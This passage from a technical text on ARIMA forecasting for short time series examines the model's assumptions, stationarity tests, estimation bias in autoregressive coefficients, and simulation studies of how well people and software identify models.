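The algorithm leaves some of the work to its user. When Hyndman and Khandakar demonstrated it on four real series, they took logarithms of one themselves, because ARIMA models assume a constant variance. The algorithm also doesn't test the residuals. It selects the model with the best score among those it tried, but all of them may fit badly, so the user still has to plot the residuals and run the Ljung-Box test.

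## The assumptions behind the forecasts

Box-Jenkins forecasts depend on seven assumptions. White-noise residuals support only some of them, and few can be tested well on a short series.

| Assumption | What the forecast does if it fails | Would 20 to 50 observations show the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| The series is stationary after d differences | Heads for the wrong level, with an interval that is too narrow or too wide | Seldom, if the series is persistent |
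| The model is invertible | Rests on weights that do not fade with age | Often: an MA coefficient near −1 is a warning |
| The best forecast is a weighted sum of past values | Misses usable information | Rarely |
| The shocks are uncorrelated and have constant variance | Misses information, or has the wrong interval for current conditions | Only if the failure is large |
| The shocks are normal | Has the wrong interval, but the same point forecast | Strong skewness yes, heavy tails seldom |
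| The parameters stay the same | Returns to an outdated level | Large past changes yes, future ones never |
| The analyst chose the right model | Changes little if p or q is wrong, and a lot if d is | Seldom |

### Why "no trend" is a judgement

A persistent stationary series and a random walk can look the same over thirty readings. Take an AR(1) model with φ = 0.9, which is stationary, and write it in terms of changes:

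z(t) − z(t−1) = −0.1 z(t−1) + e(t)

A random walk differs only in lacking the first term on the right, a weekly pull towards the mean equal to a tenth of the current deviation. This pull accounts for 5% of the variance of the weekly changes, and the shocks account for the rest. A deviation takes more than six weeks to halve, so the series can spend most of a thirty-week stretch climbing or falling. Thirty such readings give an estimate of the mean about as precise as two independent readings would. Stadnytska (2006), in *Time Series Research in Psychology*, plots the autocorrelations of both kinds of series and finds them scarcely distinguishable.

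It is just as easy to mistake a random walk for a series with a fixed mean. Any thirty readings from a random walk have an average, with some readings above it and some below, so the series seems to return to that level even though the process has no tendency to do so.

A slowly moving level is even harder to see. Suppose each reading is a level plus white noise, and the level takes a random step each week with a standard deviation one-tenth that of the noise. After thirty weeks the level has typically moved by about half the noise's standard deviation, which few people would notice on a plot.

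### What the tests can detect

A random walk has a unit root, meaning that φ equals 1. The Dickey-Fuller test starts from the hypothesis that the series has a unit root. It regresses each change on the previous reading, as in the equation above, and rejects the hypothesis if the estimated coefficient, φ − 1, is far enough below zero.

For the thirty readings of the worked example, least squares gave φ = 0.48, so the coefficient is −0.52. Its standard error is about 0.17, giving a ratio of about −3.0. Because a random walk also tends to produce negative ratios, the test needs stricter critical values than an ordinary regression, where this ratio would be strong evidence. The 5% critical value for thirty readings is also about −3.0, so the series only just qualifies as stationary, even though it seemed to stay near 50.

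For an AR(1) series, the ratio is typically near −√(n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)). It reaches −3 at about 27 observations if φ is 0.5, at 81 if φ is 0.8, and at 171 if φ is 0.9. At those lengths the test has very roughly an even chance of detecting that the series is stationary.

Simulation results are even less favourable. In *Selection of Unit Root Test on the Basis of Length*, Arltová and Fedorová (2016) generated 3,000 stationary AR(1) series for each value of φ from 0.01 to 0.99 and applied five tests to them. One was the augmented Dickey-Fuller test, which adds past changes to the regression to absorb any remaining autocorrelation. With 25 observations, it correctly classified at most about 70% of the series as stationary, and only when φ was below 0.15. When φ was above 0.3, it misclassified more than half. With 50 observations, it was nearly always right for φ below 0.2, and with 100, for φ up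 to 0.6.

Other tests did not solve the problem. The Phillips-Perron test, which corrects the Dickey-Fuller statistic instead of adding past changes, correctly classified as stationary over 80% of series with φ below 0.2 at n = 25, but its power was also very low when φ was higher. Two newer tests, designed to do better when φ is close to 1, correctly classified fewer than 40% of the series with 25 observations.

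The test's result also depends on how many past changes the regression includes. Stadnytska simulated series of 100 observations with φ = 0.8 around a straight-line trend. The augmented test, with a trend term included, correctly classified 57% of them as stationary with one past change and 18% with six.

The KPSS test starts from the hypothesis that a series is stationary, and its result depends on how many lags the analyst includes when adjusting for autocorrelation. Shin, one of the test's inventors, measured this effect in *Testing Economic Time Series for Stationarity and Nonstationarity* (1992), using 20,000 simulated series per case. The table gives the percentage of series for which the test rejected stationarity at the 5% level. The series in the first three rows are stationary, so every rejection there is a mistake.

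| True process | n = 30, no lags | n = 30, 2 lags | n = 30, 8 lags | n = 50, no lags | n = 50, 3 lags | n = 50, 10 lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), φ = 0.2 | 11.8 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 11.8 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| AR(1), φ = 0.5 | 32.1 | 11.4 | 0.5 | 33.1 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| AR(1), φ = 0.8 | 65.4 | 30.1 | 0.7 | 72.5 | 26.4 | 3.9 |
| Random walk | 88.7 | 64.1 | 5.9 | 95.9 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Without a lag adjustment, ordinary autocorrelation makes the test falsely indicate a wandering level. If the adjustment uses many lags, the test hardly ever rejects at n = 30. Two or three lags are a tolerable compromise, but the result is still weak evidence. With thirty observations and two lags, a random walk is only about twice as likely to produce a rejection as an AR(1) series with φ = 0.8, and about half as likely to produce a non-rejection. An analyst who began with even odds between the two would end at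 about two to one in favor of the random walk after a rejection, or in favor of the AR(1) series after a non-rejection.

The test rarely detects the slowly moving level described above. Shin found that, with the short adjustment, the test rejected stationarity for 11% of such series at n = 30 and 23% at n = 50.

Running both tests is sensible, and Arltová and Fedorová recommend the KPSS test only as a complement to the others. On a short series, though, probably neither test will reject its own hypothesis. This also happens with longer series. Shin reviews results for 14 American economic series, from tests that allowed for a trend. The Dickey-Fuller approach rejected a unit root for two of them, and the KPSS test rejected stationarity for five. Both tests rejected their hypotheses for industrial production, and neither did for eight of the series.

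### What d does to a long forecast

When a test is inconclusive, the analyst must still choose d and decide whether to include a constant, and these choices largely determine the long-range forecast. As R-bloggers' *Constants and ARIMA models in R* explains, a model with d = 0 and a constant eventually forecasts the mean of the data. With d = 1 and no constant, the forecast settles at a level determined by the last few observations. With d = 1 and a constant, it follows a straight line whose slope is the average of the past changes.

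That average depends only on the two ends of the series. The example readings start at 47 and end at 56, so the slope is 9/29, or 0.31 a week, with a standard error of about 0.87. There is no real evidence of a trend here, but the line still rises by more than six units in twenty weeks:

| Model of the thirty readings | Forecast 20 weeks ahead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1), d = 0 | 50 | 41 to 59 |
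| Random walk, d = 1, no constant | 56 | 15 to 97 |
| Random walk with constant, d = 1 | 62 | 21 to 103 |

If the series is stationary, the two random-walk forecasts project a temporary deviation forward as if it were permanent, and their intervals are far too wide. If the series is a random walk, the AR(1) model's intervals are too narrow. For example, if the analyst fits φ = 0.8 to a random walk, the model's 95% interval twelve weeks ahead is about ±3.3 shock standard deviations. The sum of the twelve new shocks alone has a standard deviation of 3.5 in the same units, so the interval would contain the outcome at most about 65% of the time.

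A wrong model sometimes forecasts better than the true one. In *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, Diebold and Kilian (1999) compared three strategies on simulated AR(1) series with a trend: never difference, always difference, or use a Dickey-Fuller test to decide. They ran 20,000 trials for each combination of φ, sample size (25 to 1,000) and horizon (1 to 100 steps).

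When φ was 0.5, the undifferenced model forecast more accurately at every sample size and horizon. When φ was 0.9, differencing gave better forecasts in small samples, even though the series was stationary around its trend. Least squares underestimates φ when n is small and occasionally gives a value above 1, which makes the forecast diverge. Differencing avoids both problems by setting φ to 1. With more data the advantage disappeared, and at long horizons the differenced model's mean squared error approached twice that of the undifferenced model.

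Letting the Dickey-Fuller test decide whether to difference was nearly always at least as good as always differencing. In a version of the experiment modelled on annual data, with φ = 0.9, it also beat never differencing for samples of up to 70 observations. The test's low power helped because it kept the differenced model in just the cases where it forecast well.

These results make differencing look better than it is for a series without a trend. The undifferenced model in the experiment had to estimate a trend line as well as φ, and Diebold and Kilian say that the bias in φ matters more in models with trends. For a series with no trend and moderate autocorrelation, d = 0 is the better default. Makridakis and Hibon found that differencing made forecasts of real series less accurate. An estimate of φ around 0.9 or higher is a reason to compare the forecasts with and without differencing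 rather than trust either test.

### Invertibility

A model is invertible if the analyst can recover the latest shock from the readings, using weights that fade with age. For an MA(1) model,

e(t) = z(t) − θ z(t−1) + θ² z(t−2) − …

and the weights fade if θ lies strictly between −1 and 1. Usually this assumption costs nothing, because the analyst can choose the invertible solution, as with 0.63 in the worked example. At θ = −1 no such alternative exists, and a reading from thirty weeks ago counts as much as today's.

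An MA(1) coefficient of −1 usually results from differencing a series that did not need it. If a series is white noise, e(t), around a fixed mean, its changes are e(t) − e(t−1), which is an MA(1) model with θ = −1. Shin shows that testing a series for stationarity amounts to testing whether its differences have this coefficient.

An MA term can almost undo the damage of differencing by mistake. *13 ARIMA Models*, a textbook chapter, also shows that an ARIMA(0,1,1) forecast is exponential smoothing with α = 1 + θ. With θ = −0.95 and thirty readings, the weights decline slowly from 0.050 on the newest reading to 0.011 on the oldest, and the remaining 21% falls on the assumed starting level. If that level is sensible, the forecast is close to the plain average and so nearly right.

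Even on thirty observations, an MA coefficient near −1 after differencing is a good reason to go back and try d = 0. Automatic software can prevent this correction by rejecting a model so close to the limit of invertibility. It may then choose a differenced model that gives recent readings too much weight.

### Jumps and stray readings

If a series truly lacks trend and seasonality, the forecaster does not have to choose seasonal orders, extrapolate a slope, or apply seasonal differencing, which would use up twelve of perhaps thirty-six monthly readings. But the level can still jump, single readings can be wrong, and the variance can change.

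Consider thirty weekly readings that are white noise with a standard deviation of 4, around a level of 46 for the first fifteen weeks and 54 for the rest. No week influences the next. The overall mean is 50, so every reading is on average 4 below or 4 above it. Of the 29 pairs of neighbours, 28 lie on the same side of the jump and contribute a product of about +16 each, and one pair straddles it and contributes −16. The squared deviations average 32, half from the jump and half from the noise. The lag-one autocorrelation is therefore about

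(27 × 16) / (30 × 32) = 0.45

The same value led to an AR(1) model in the worked example. Here it comes from a single jump in the level, which the fitted model represents as persistence. If the last reading is 56, the model forecasts 52.7, 51.2 and 50.5 for the next three weeks, approaching 50, a level the series has never had. Unless the level jumps again, the right forecast is 54 every week.

The standard checks give little warning. The autocorrelation at lag two is about 0.40, where an AR(1) model implies 0.20, but the partial autocorrelation at that lag is only 0.25, inside the ±0.37 band. The residuals would usually pass the Ljung-Box test too. The KPSS statistic, with a two-lag adjustment, would be about 0.7, above the critical value of 0.46, so automatic software would probably difference the series. The differenced model would also be wrong, since the level doesn't wander, but its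 forecasts would stay near the recent readings and be more accurate than the AR(1) model's.

This jump would be obvious on a plot, because the two halves differ by more than five standard errors. A jump of 4 units would be much harder to spot. It would raise the autocorrelation only to about 0.18, and the mean forecast would be 2 units off. A large jump in the last week or two is visible, but it could equally be a pair of stray readings. *Level Shifts, Temporary Changes and forecasting* (1995) finds that untreated shifts make ARIMA point forecasts considerably less accurate, by an amount that depends on the timing of the shifts and the type of model.

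An outlier, or stray reading, can carry over directly into the forecast, and it also biases the estimated coefficients. Ledolter (1989), in *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models*, derived how much one ignored outlier increases the forecast error. Ledolter found the increase rather small unless the outlier came near the end of the series, but the prediction intervals were quite sensitive to the outlier.

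The worked example shows both effects. If someone types 76 instead of 56 for the last reading, next week's AR(1) forecast rises by 0.45 × 20, or 9 units. The same error of 20 in a typical mid-series reading does not enter the forecast directly, but it lowers the lag-one autocorrelation from 0.45 to about 0.26, so the analyst would choose the plain mean using either the band or AICc. It also raises the residual standard deviation from 4 to about 5.5, which widens next week's interval by more than a third. In a series of 500 readings, the same mid-series error would hardly change these estimates.

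Outliers can also affect the choice of d. Afonso-Rodríguez (2012) notes that they change the false-alarm rates and power of many unit-root and stationarity tests. Before running a test, an analyst with thirty readings should therefore look at the plot and ask whoever collected the data about anything odd.

### The shocks

An ARMA forecast is a weighted sum of past values, but some series follow other rules. In the earlier example, where each value depends on the product of two past shocks, a forecast that used this rule would reduce the mean squared error from 1.25 to 1 if the shocks have variance 1. A search through nonlinear models might find the rule with a thousand observations, but with thirty it would be more likely to find a chance pattern.

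Correlation left in the shocks is a milder problem. Thirty residuals are too few to reliably detect a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.3, but a model that used it could reduce the error variance by only 0.3², or 9%, and the typical error by about 5%.

A change in variance makes the forecast interval wrong but leaves the point forecast roughly right. Suppose the shocks have a variance of 8 in the first half of the series and 24 in the second. The model estimates the average, 16, and sets next week's 95% interval at ±7.8. If the recent variance persists, the interval will contain only 89% of outcomes. With fifteen readings in each half, a standard test for a difference in variance needs a ratio of about 3 to reach significance, so it would miss this threefold change about half the time.

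Only the intervals require normal shocks; the point forecast is the best weighted sum of past values whatever the distribution. If the shocks are not normal, an interval can still have the right overall coverage but miss mostly on one side. Suppose the shocks follow an exponential distribution, shifted to have mean zero, as they might if most weeks are quiet and a few are very busy. The usual one-step interval then contains about 95% of outcomes, but every miss is on the high side. A manager who planned staffing around the upper limit would have too few staff twice as often as expected. A histogram of thirty residuals would usually show skewness this strong. Heavy tails are harder to detect because they show up only in rare extreme values, which a short series may not contain.

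### The future and the choice of model

No test on past data can show that the parameters will stay the same. If the level jumps just after the last reading, the mean forecast and the AR(1) forecast both keep returning to the old level, and new data corrects them slowly. If thirty readings preceded the jump, the mean will have absorbed only a quarter of it ten weeks later, while exponential smoothing with α = 0.3 will have absorbed 97%. If jumps are plausible, that favors exponential smoothing, although it will follow noise more closely when the level is stable.

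*Forecasting*, a chapter of Box and Jenkins's book, assumes the model is known but warns that estimation errors can seriously affect forecasts based on few data points. Choosing p and q matters much less than choosing d. In the examples, confusing AR(1) with MA(1) barely changed the forecasts, but a mistake about d moved the twenty-week forecast by 6 units in a model without a constant and by 12 in a model with one.

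## What theory says can be gained on a short series

Theory sets an upper limit on how much an ARMA model can improve on the mean forecast. It also gives approximate formulas for how much of that improvement the forecaster loses by estimating the coefficients from a few dozen observations.

### The ceiling

Suppose that the forecaster knows the true mean and the true φ of an AR(1) series. The lecture notes *Forecasting with Box-Jenkins Models* derive the mean squared error of the best forecast h steps ahead:

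σ² (1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ^(2(h−1)))

Here σ² is the variance of the shocks. As h grows, the mean squared error rises towards V = σ²/(1 − φ²), the variance of the series. Adding up the terms gives V(1 − φ^(2h)). The mean forecast has a mean squared error of V at every horizon, so the AR(1) model removes a share φ^(2h) of it. The root mean squared error (RMSE), which is in the units of the data, falls by the proportion 1 − √(1 − φ^(2h)).

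| φ | Share of variance forecast, 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Reduction in RMSE, 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.0% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 25.0% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.7 | 49.0% | 24.0% | 11.8% | 28.6% | 12.8% | 6.1% |

When the autocorrelation is 0.5, even a perfect AR(1) model leaves 75% of the variance unexplained one step ahead and 98% three steps ahead. Over the first six steps together, it reduces RMSE by less than 3%. A comparison that averages over several horizons will therefore show little advantage for the model unless the series is quite persistent.

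The gain also varies from week to week, because the AR(1) forecast departs from the mean in proportion to how far the last reading did. In the worked example, φ was 0.45, σ was 4 and the last reading was 6 above the mean. If those coefficients are right, the expected reduction in RMSE for the next week is 17%, against 11% in an average week. If the last reading had been 50, equal to the mean, the two forecasts would have been identical.

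A gain of this size will rarely be detectable on a single series. With φ = 0.5 and known coefficients, the expected difference in squared error reaches twice its standard error only after about 90 one-step forecasts.

Other ARMA models have ceilings too. In terms of the ψ weights of Wold's representation, the share of variance that can be forecast h steps ahead is

[ψh² + ψ(h+1)² + …] / [1 + ψ1² + ψ2² + …]

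For an MA(1) model, the share of variance that can be forecast is θ²/(1 + θ²) one step ahead, which can't exceed one half, and zero after that. With θ = 0.63, the one-step share is 28%. An AR(1) model with the same lag-one autocorrelation of 0.45 can forecast only 20% of the variance one step ahead, but it can also forecast a little two steps ahead. These limits apply only to forecasts that are weighted sums of past values.

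### Why estimates of φ are too low

Estimates of φ from a short series with positive autocorrelation are too small on average, partly because the forecaster also has to estimate the mean from the same data.

White noise is the simplest case. Deviations from the sample mean add up to zero. Expanding the square of that sum shows that the products of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different deviations add up to minus the sum of the squared deviations. All pairs are alike in white noise, so the n − 1 neighbouring pairs contribute on average 1/n of that total. The expected value of r(1) is therefore exactly −1/n, although the true autocorrelation is zero.

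For an AR(1) series the approximate biases are:

sample autocorrelation r(1): −(1 + 4φ)/n

least squares: −(1 + 3φ)/n

Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015) give the first formula in *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*. Kendall published the second in 1954, as did Marriott and Pope in the same volume of *Biometrika*. The first has an extra φ/n because r(1) divides a sum of n − 1 products by a sum of n squares. If the forecaster knows the mean, the least-squares bias is only −2φ/n. Zhang and McLeod (2005), in *Computer Algebra Derivation of the Bias of Linear Estimators of Autoregressive Models*, obtained both least-squares expressions for a closely related estimator.

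Maximum likelihood has the same approximate bias as least squares, but Krone and colleagues print it as (−3φ + 1)/n. The plus sign before the 1 must be a mistake, because it would give white noise a positive average estimate and would put the bias for φ = 0.5 and n = 20 at −0.025 instead of −0.125. *Higher-order asymptotic expansions of the least-squares estimation bias…* (Kiviet and Phillips, 2009) and *Predictive Regressions* (Amihud and Hurvich, 2002) both quote the 1954 result with a minus sign.

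The next table applies the formulas, with the standard error √((1 − φ²)/n) for comparison.

| φ | n | Bias of r(1) | Bias of least squares or likelihood | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | −0.110 | −0.095 | 0.213 |
| 0.3 | 50 | −0.044 | −0.038 | 0.135 |
| 0.3 | 100 | −0.022 | −0.019 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 20 | −0.150 | −0.125 | 0.194 |
| 0.5 | 50 | −0.060 | −0.050 | 0.122 |
| 0.5 | 100 | −0.030 | −0.025 | 0.087 |
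| 0.7 | 20 | −0.190 | −0.155 | 0.160 |
| 0.7 | 50 | −0.076 | −0.062 | 0.101 |
| 0.7 | 100 | −0.038 | −0.031 | 0.071 |

The bias in the estimate of the autoregressive coefficient φ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of readings, but the standard error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so bias is mainly a problem in short series. With φ = 0.7 and twenty readings, the bias is about as large as the standard error.

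The least-squares formula is accurate for moderate φ. At φ = 0.5 and n = 25 it gives a bias of −0.100, and simulations by Kiviet and Phillips give −0.099. Kendall doubted the formula for φ close to 1, and adding the next term of the expansion makes it less accurate there. At φ = 0.99 and n = 25, the longer formula gives −0.78, the shorter one −0.16 and the simulations −0.19.

A forecaster can add the estimated bias back. Amihud and Hurvich, who needed a less biased φ for financial regressions, use

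corrected φ = φ + (1 + 3φ)/n + 3(1 + 3φ)/n²

where φ on the right is the least-squares estimate. For the worked example this turns 0.48 into 0.57 and raises next week's forecast from 52.9 to 53.4. However, the correction also stretches the random error in the estimate, by 11% at n = 30. By these formulas, the corrected estimate has the smaller mean squared error only if the true φ is above about 0.45.

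Estimation bias has little effect on point forecasts. In a first-order autoregression with φ = 0.5 and n = 30, it adds less than 1% of the shock variance to the one-step mean squared error. *Estimation Bias in the First-Order Autoregressive Model and Its Impact on Predictions* (2009) also finds little effect on point forecasts, but it finds that the bias makes prediction intervals too narrow beyond the first step.

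Estimates for larger models are also biased. For an AR(2) model with an unknown mean, Zhang and McLeod give the bias of the second coefficient as −(2 + 4φ2)/n. If the series is really AR(1), so that φ2 is zero, the estimate of φ2 will average −2/n, or about −0.07 with thirty readings. The worked example also gave −0.07, so its small second coefficient is what an AR(1) series would produce on average.

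Yule-Walker estimates can be much worse than least-squares estimates when the series is persistent and the model has several terms. Zhang and McLeod calculated the biases for an AR(3) model whose partial autocorrelations are all 0.65. At n = 50, their figures imply a bias in the third coefficient of about −0.09 for least squares and −0.24 for Yule-Walker. Least squares or maximum likelihood is the better choice for such a model.

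Adding a trend term increases the bias further. Van Giersbergen (2004), in *On the Effect of Deterministic Terms on the Bias in Stable AR*, shows that an intercept and a trend together add twice as much bias as an intercept alone. For an AR(1) model with both terms, the total bias is about −(2 + 4φ)/n. With φ = 0.5 and n = 25, that is −0.16, compared with −0.10 for an intercept alone. This is a good reason to leave out the trend term when the series has no trend.

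### What each coefficient costs

An error in estimating φ adds (estimated φ − true φ) × z(n) to next week's forecast error, where z(n) is the last deviation from the mean. The first factor has a variance of about (1 − φ²)/n, and the second has a variance of σ²/(1 − φ²). Multiplying the two variances cancels 1 − φ² and leaves about σ²/n.

Estimating φ therefore costs about one n-th of the shock variance, whatever the true φ is. The cost is the same when φ is zero and the model has no use for the coefficient. Estimating the mean costs another σ²/n, so the one-step mean squared error of an estimated AR(1) model is about

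σ² (1 + 2/n)

The same reasoning covers longer autoregressions. Ledolter and Abraham (1981), in *Parsimony and Its Importance in Time Series Forecasting*, derived the approximate error variance of models with more parameters than they need. Armstrong (1984), in *Forecasting by Extrapolation*, summarises their result as an increase of 1/n in the mean squared error, but more exactly, each unneeded coefficient adds 1/n of the shock variance. Fitting an AR(4) model to 25 readings of white noise therefore adds 16% of the shock variance, which makes the RMSE about 7% larger than that of the mean forecast. This loss is about half the gain possible from a perfectly known φ of 0.5.

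Needless coefficients improve the fit but worsen the forecasts. Each one lowers the average squared residual by about σ²/n and raises the expected squared forecast error by the same amount, so the gap between the two widens by about 2σ²/n per coefficient. The AIC penalty of 2 per coefficient offsets this gap. Armstrong warns that the better fit of complex models does not carry over to forecasts, and that the danger is greatest when data are scarce.

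Using too few coefficients can also make forecasts worse. Ledolter and Abraham ran a simulation that approximated an MA(1) series with a long autoregression. A calculation for θ = 0.63 and thirty readings shows the difficulty. The last column adds σ²/n for each AR or MA coefficient but not for the mean, which every model must estimate.

| Model fitted to an MA(1) series | Error variance with the best coefficients | With the cost of estimating them |
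|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 1.11 σ² | 1.15 σ² |
| AR(2) | 1.04 σ² | 1.11 σ² |
| AR(4) | 1.01 σ² | 1.14 σ² |
| MA(1) | 1.00 σ² | 1.03 σ² |

The best autoregression has two terms, and its mean squared error is about 7% above that of the MA(1) model. With more data, the best autoregression would be longer and the gap would be smaller. Armstrong also cites a 1980 simulation by Bunn in which errors grew when the model was either too complex or too simple.

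A needless trend line is an important exception to the 1/n rule. It adds about 3σ²/n to the mean squared error of the next-step forecast, because the forecast lies beyond the end of the data, where an error in the slope has the most effect. With thirty readings, the increase is 11% of the shock variance, and it grows with the horizon.

### When an AR(1) model beats the mean

The mean forecast also has to estimate the mean, which raises its one-step mean squared error from V to about V(1 + 1/n). Since σ² equals (1 − φ²)V, the AR(1) model has the smaller error when

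(1 − φ²)(1 + 2/n) < 1 + 1/n

which simplifies to φ² > 1/(n + 2). For practical purposes, the AR(1) model wins if the size of φ exceeds 1/√n. The threshold is 0.20 with 25 readings, 0.14 with 50 and 0.10 with 100. The same threshold applies roughly to any further AR coefficient: it pays for itself if the partial autocorrelation at that lag is larger than 1/√n.

This is half the ±2/√n band that analysts use for identification. They use the band to test whether φ is zero and reject that hypothesis only on strong evidence, whereas a forecaster only needs the model to be better on average. With 25 readings and a true φ of 0.3, the AR(1) model is worth fitting, yet most samples will give an autocorrelation inside the band.

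The gain just above the threshold is small. For φ = 0.3 and n = 25, having to estimate φ reduces the possible improvement in RMSE from 4.6% to 2.7%. For φ = 0.5, the improvement falls only from 13.4% to about 11.5%, so most of the benefit of moderate autocorrelation remains even on a short series.

The threshold applies to the true φ, but the forecaster has only an estimate. In the worked example, values from 0.13 to 0.77 lie within two standard errors of the estimate of 0.45. Across that range, the formulas imply that using the AR(1) model could do anything from raising RMSE by less than 1% to lowering it by 35%.

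Forecasters usually use the data to decide whether to include the coefficient, and this also adds forecast error. The table compares four policies on 25 readings. It gives the expected increase in one-step mean squared error over that of a forecaster who knows φ, as a percentage of the shock variance. The calculation treats the estimates of φ as normally distributed and unbiased, and leaves out the error from estimating the mean.

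| True φ | Always the mean | Always AR(1) | AR(1) if r(1) is outside ±2/√n | AR(1) if it has the lower AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 19 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 56 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

At the break-even point, selecting by either rule is slightly worse than committing to one forecast in advance. A selection rule includes the coefficient mainly when chance has made the estimate too large, and it omits the coefficient in many samples where it would have helped. At φ = 0.4, selecting by the identification band adds three times as much forecast error as always using AR(1). AICc does better there because it has a lower threshold for including the coefficient, but it also includes it more often when φ is zero.

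Based on the table, an AR(1) model is a reasonable default for a short stationary series. If φ is zero, the unnecessary coefficient adds 4% of the shock variance to the mean squared error, which raises RMSE by about 2%. If φ is 0.6, omitting the coefficient adds fourteen times as much to the mean squared error. Correcting for the bias in the estimate of φ would add only one or two points to the AR(1) column at 0.4 and 0.6. The default is harder to justify if most of the series are close to white noise, and the table doesn't support a long search over p and q, where every additional candidate is another chance to fit noise.

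The case for using an AR(1) forecast instead of the mean is also weaker at longer horizons. The two-step forecast uses φ², which has a larger relative estimation error than φ, and the break-even value of φ roughly doubles, to about 0.4 at n = 25. At that value, even a perfect model could remove less than 3% of the variance. Beyond the first step or two, the AR(1) forecast of a weakly correlated series is nearly the same as the mean, so their errors are nearly the same too.

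All these formulas drop terms of order 1/n² and treat the error in the estimate of φ as unrelated to the last reading. They also assume normal shocks and an AR(1) process whose parameters never change. They are least reliable when n is below about 20 or φ is close to 1.

### Where the naive forecast fits in

The error of the naive forecast is the change from one reading to the next, which has a variance of 2V(1 − φ). The error of the mean forecast has a variance of V if the mean is known, so the naive forecast is more accurate only if φ exceeds 0.5. Having to estimate the mean lowers this threshold slightly, to about 0.48 with 25 readings.

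For any stationary series, not just an AR(1), the naive forecast beats the known mean h steps ahead only if the autocorrelation at lag h is above one half. The autocorrelation of an MA(1) series never exceeds one half. An AR(1) series needs a φ above about 0.71 at two steps and 0.79 at three.

A MASE just below 1 is therefore poor on white noise but respectable on a moderately persistent series. The mean forecast's expected one-step score is 0.71 on white noise, as before, but 1 on a series with φ = 0.5, where an AR(1) model with known coefficients would score 0.87.

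The naive forecast can also beat an estimated AR(1) model, because it requires no estimation. Its mean squared error is 2σ²/(1 + φ), which is smaller than the estimated model's σ²(1 + 2/n) when φ is greater than (n − 2)/(n + 2). That threshold is 0.85 for 25 readings and 0.92 for 50. In Diebold and Kilian's simulations, differencing also helped in small samples when φ was 0.9.

With 25 readings, the one-step RMSE of the three forecasts, in units of the shock standard deviation, is approximately:

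| True φ | Mean | Estimated AR(1) | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.41 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 1.04 | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 1.41 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 0.9 | 2.08 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

The AR(1) figure in the last row is too favorable, since it leaves out a bias that is large for such a persistent series. In the other rows the AR(1) model is never far from the best of the three, while the mean and the naive forecast each do badly at one end of the range of φ. A forecaster who knew that φ was small would still choose the mean, and one who knew it was close to 1 would choose the naive forecast.

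## Simulation experiments on choosing and estimating the model

A forecaster with a real series does not know the true value of φ, or even whether the series is AR(1), and so cannot check the chosen model or estimate against the truth. Researchers can do this in simulations, where they generate series from a known model and count how often people or software recover it.

### Trained people

Velicer and Harrop (1983), in *The Reliability and Accuracy of Time Series Model Identification*, gave 12 extensively trained people 32 computer-generated series each. The series had 40 or 100 points and came from six common models, with low, medium or high dependence between neighbouring values. The participants identified the right model 28% of the time. Stadnytska reports that they were right 20% of the time with 40 points and 36% with 100. Random guessing among the six models would be right about 17%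 of the time.

With 40 points, the participants identified 46% of the MA(1) series but only 19% of the AR(1) series. This may be because a short AR(1) series tends to look like MA(1). If φ is 0.5, the true autocorrelation at lag two is 0.25, which lies inside the white-noise band of ±0.32, so the autocorrelations often seem to stop after lag one. The participants also did badly on series that needed differencing, recognising 4% of the random walks and 13% of the ARIMA(0,1,1) series.

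The statistics that analysts read are also unreliable at these lengths. In *The assessment of intervention effects in time series processes*, White (1985) found that the estimated standard errors of sample autocorrelations are too large, especially when dependence is strong, and so hide real autocorrelation. White recommended at least 90 observations.

### Automatic procedures

*Comparison of automated procedures for ARMA model identification* (Stadnytska, Braun and Werner, 2008) tested three procedures included in SAS. MINIC fits a long autoregression, treats its residuals as the unseen shocks, and chooses p and q by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). BIC resembles AIC, but its penalty per coefficient is log n (3.4 at thirty observations) instead of 2. ESACF removes a trial autoregressive part and looks for the lag after which the remaining autocorrelations are close to zero. SCAN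 looks for combinations of neighbouring values that are uncorrelated with earlier values.

Stadnytska set the results for these procedures beside those of Velicer and Harrop's participants on similar models. The figures are percentages of correct identifications:

| True model | n | Trained people | MINIC | SCAN | ESACF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 40 | 19 | 47 | 64 | 54 |
| AR(1) | 100 | 46 | 79 | 72 | 50 |
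| MA(1) | 40 | 46 | 25 | 46 | 61 |
| MA(1) | 100 | 67 | 51 | 63 | 78 |
| AR(2) | 40 | 0 | 50 | 55 | 62 |
| AR(2) | 100 | 4 | 82 | 69 | 54 |

The software was clearly better on autoregressive series, but on MA(1) series the people did as well as SCAN and better than MINIC. The people and the software worked on different series, so small differences in the table mean little.

These averages hide how much depends on the strength of the autocorrelation. In a later experiment, Stadnytska generated 1,000 series of each kind, with 50 values, and differenced them to make them stationary. The percentages of correct identifications were:

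| True model after differencing | MINIC | SCAN | ESACF |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 67 | 67 | 80 |
| AR(1), coefficient of size 0.2 | 18 | 24 | 11 |
| AR(1), 0.5 | 53 | 71 | 43 |
| AR(1), 0.8 | 66 | 74 | 65 |
| MA(1), 0.2 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| MA(1), 0.5 | 31 | 31 | 52 |
| MA(1), 0.8 | 34 | 63 | 78 |

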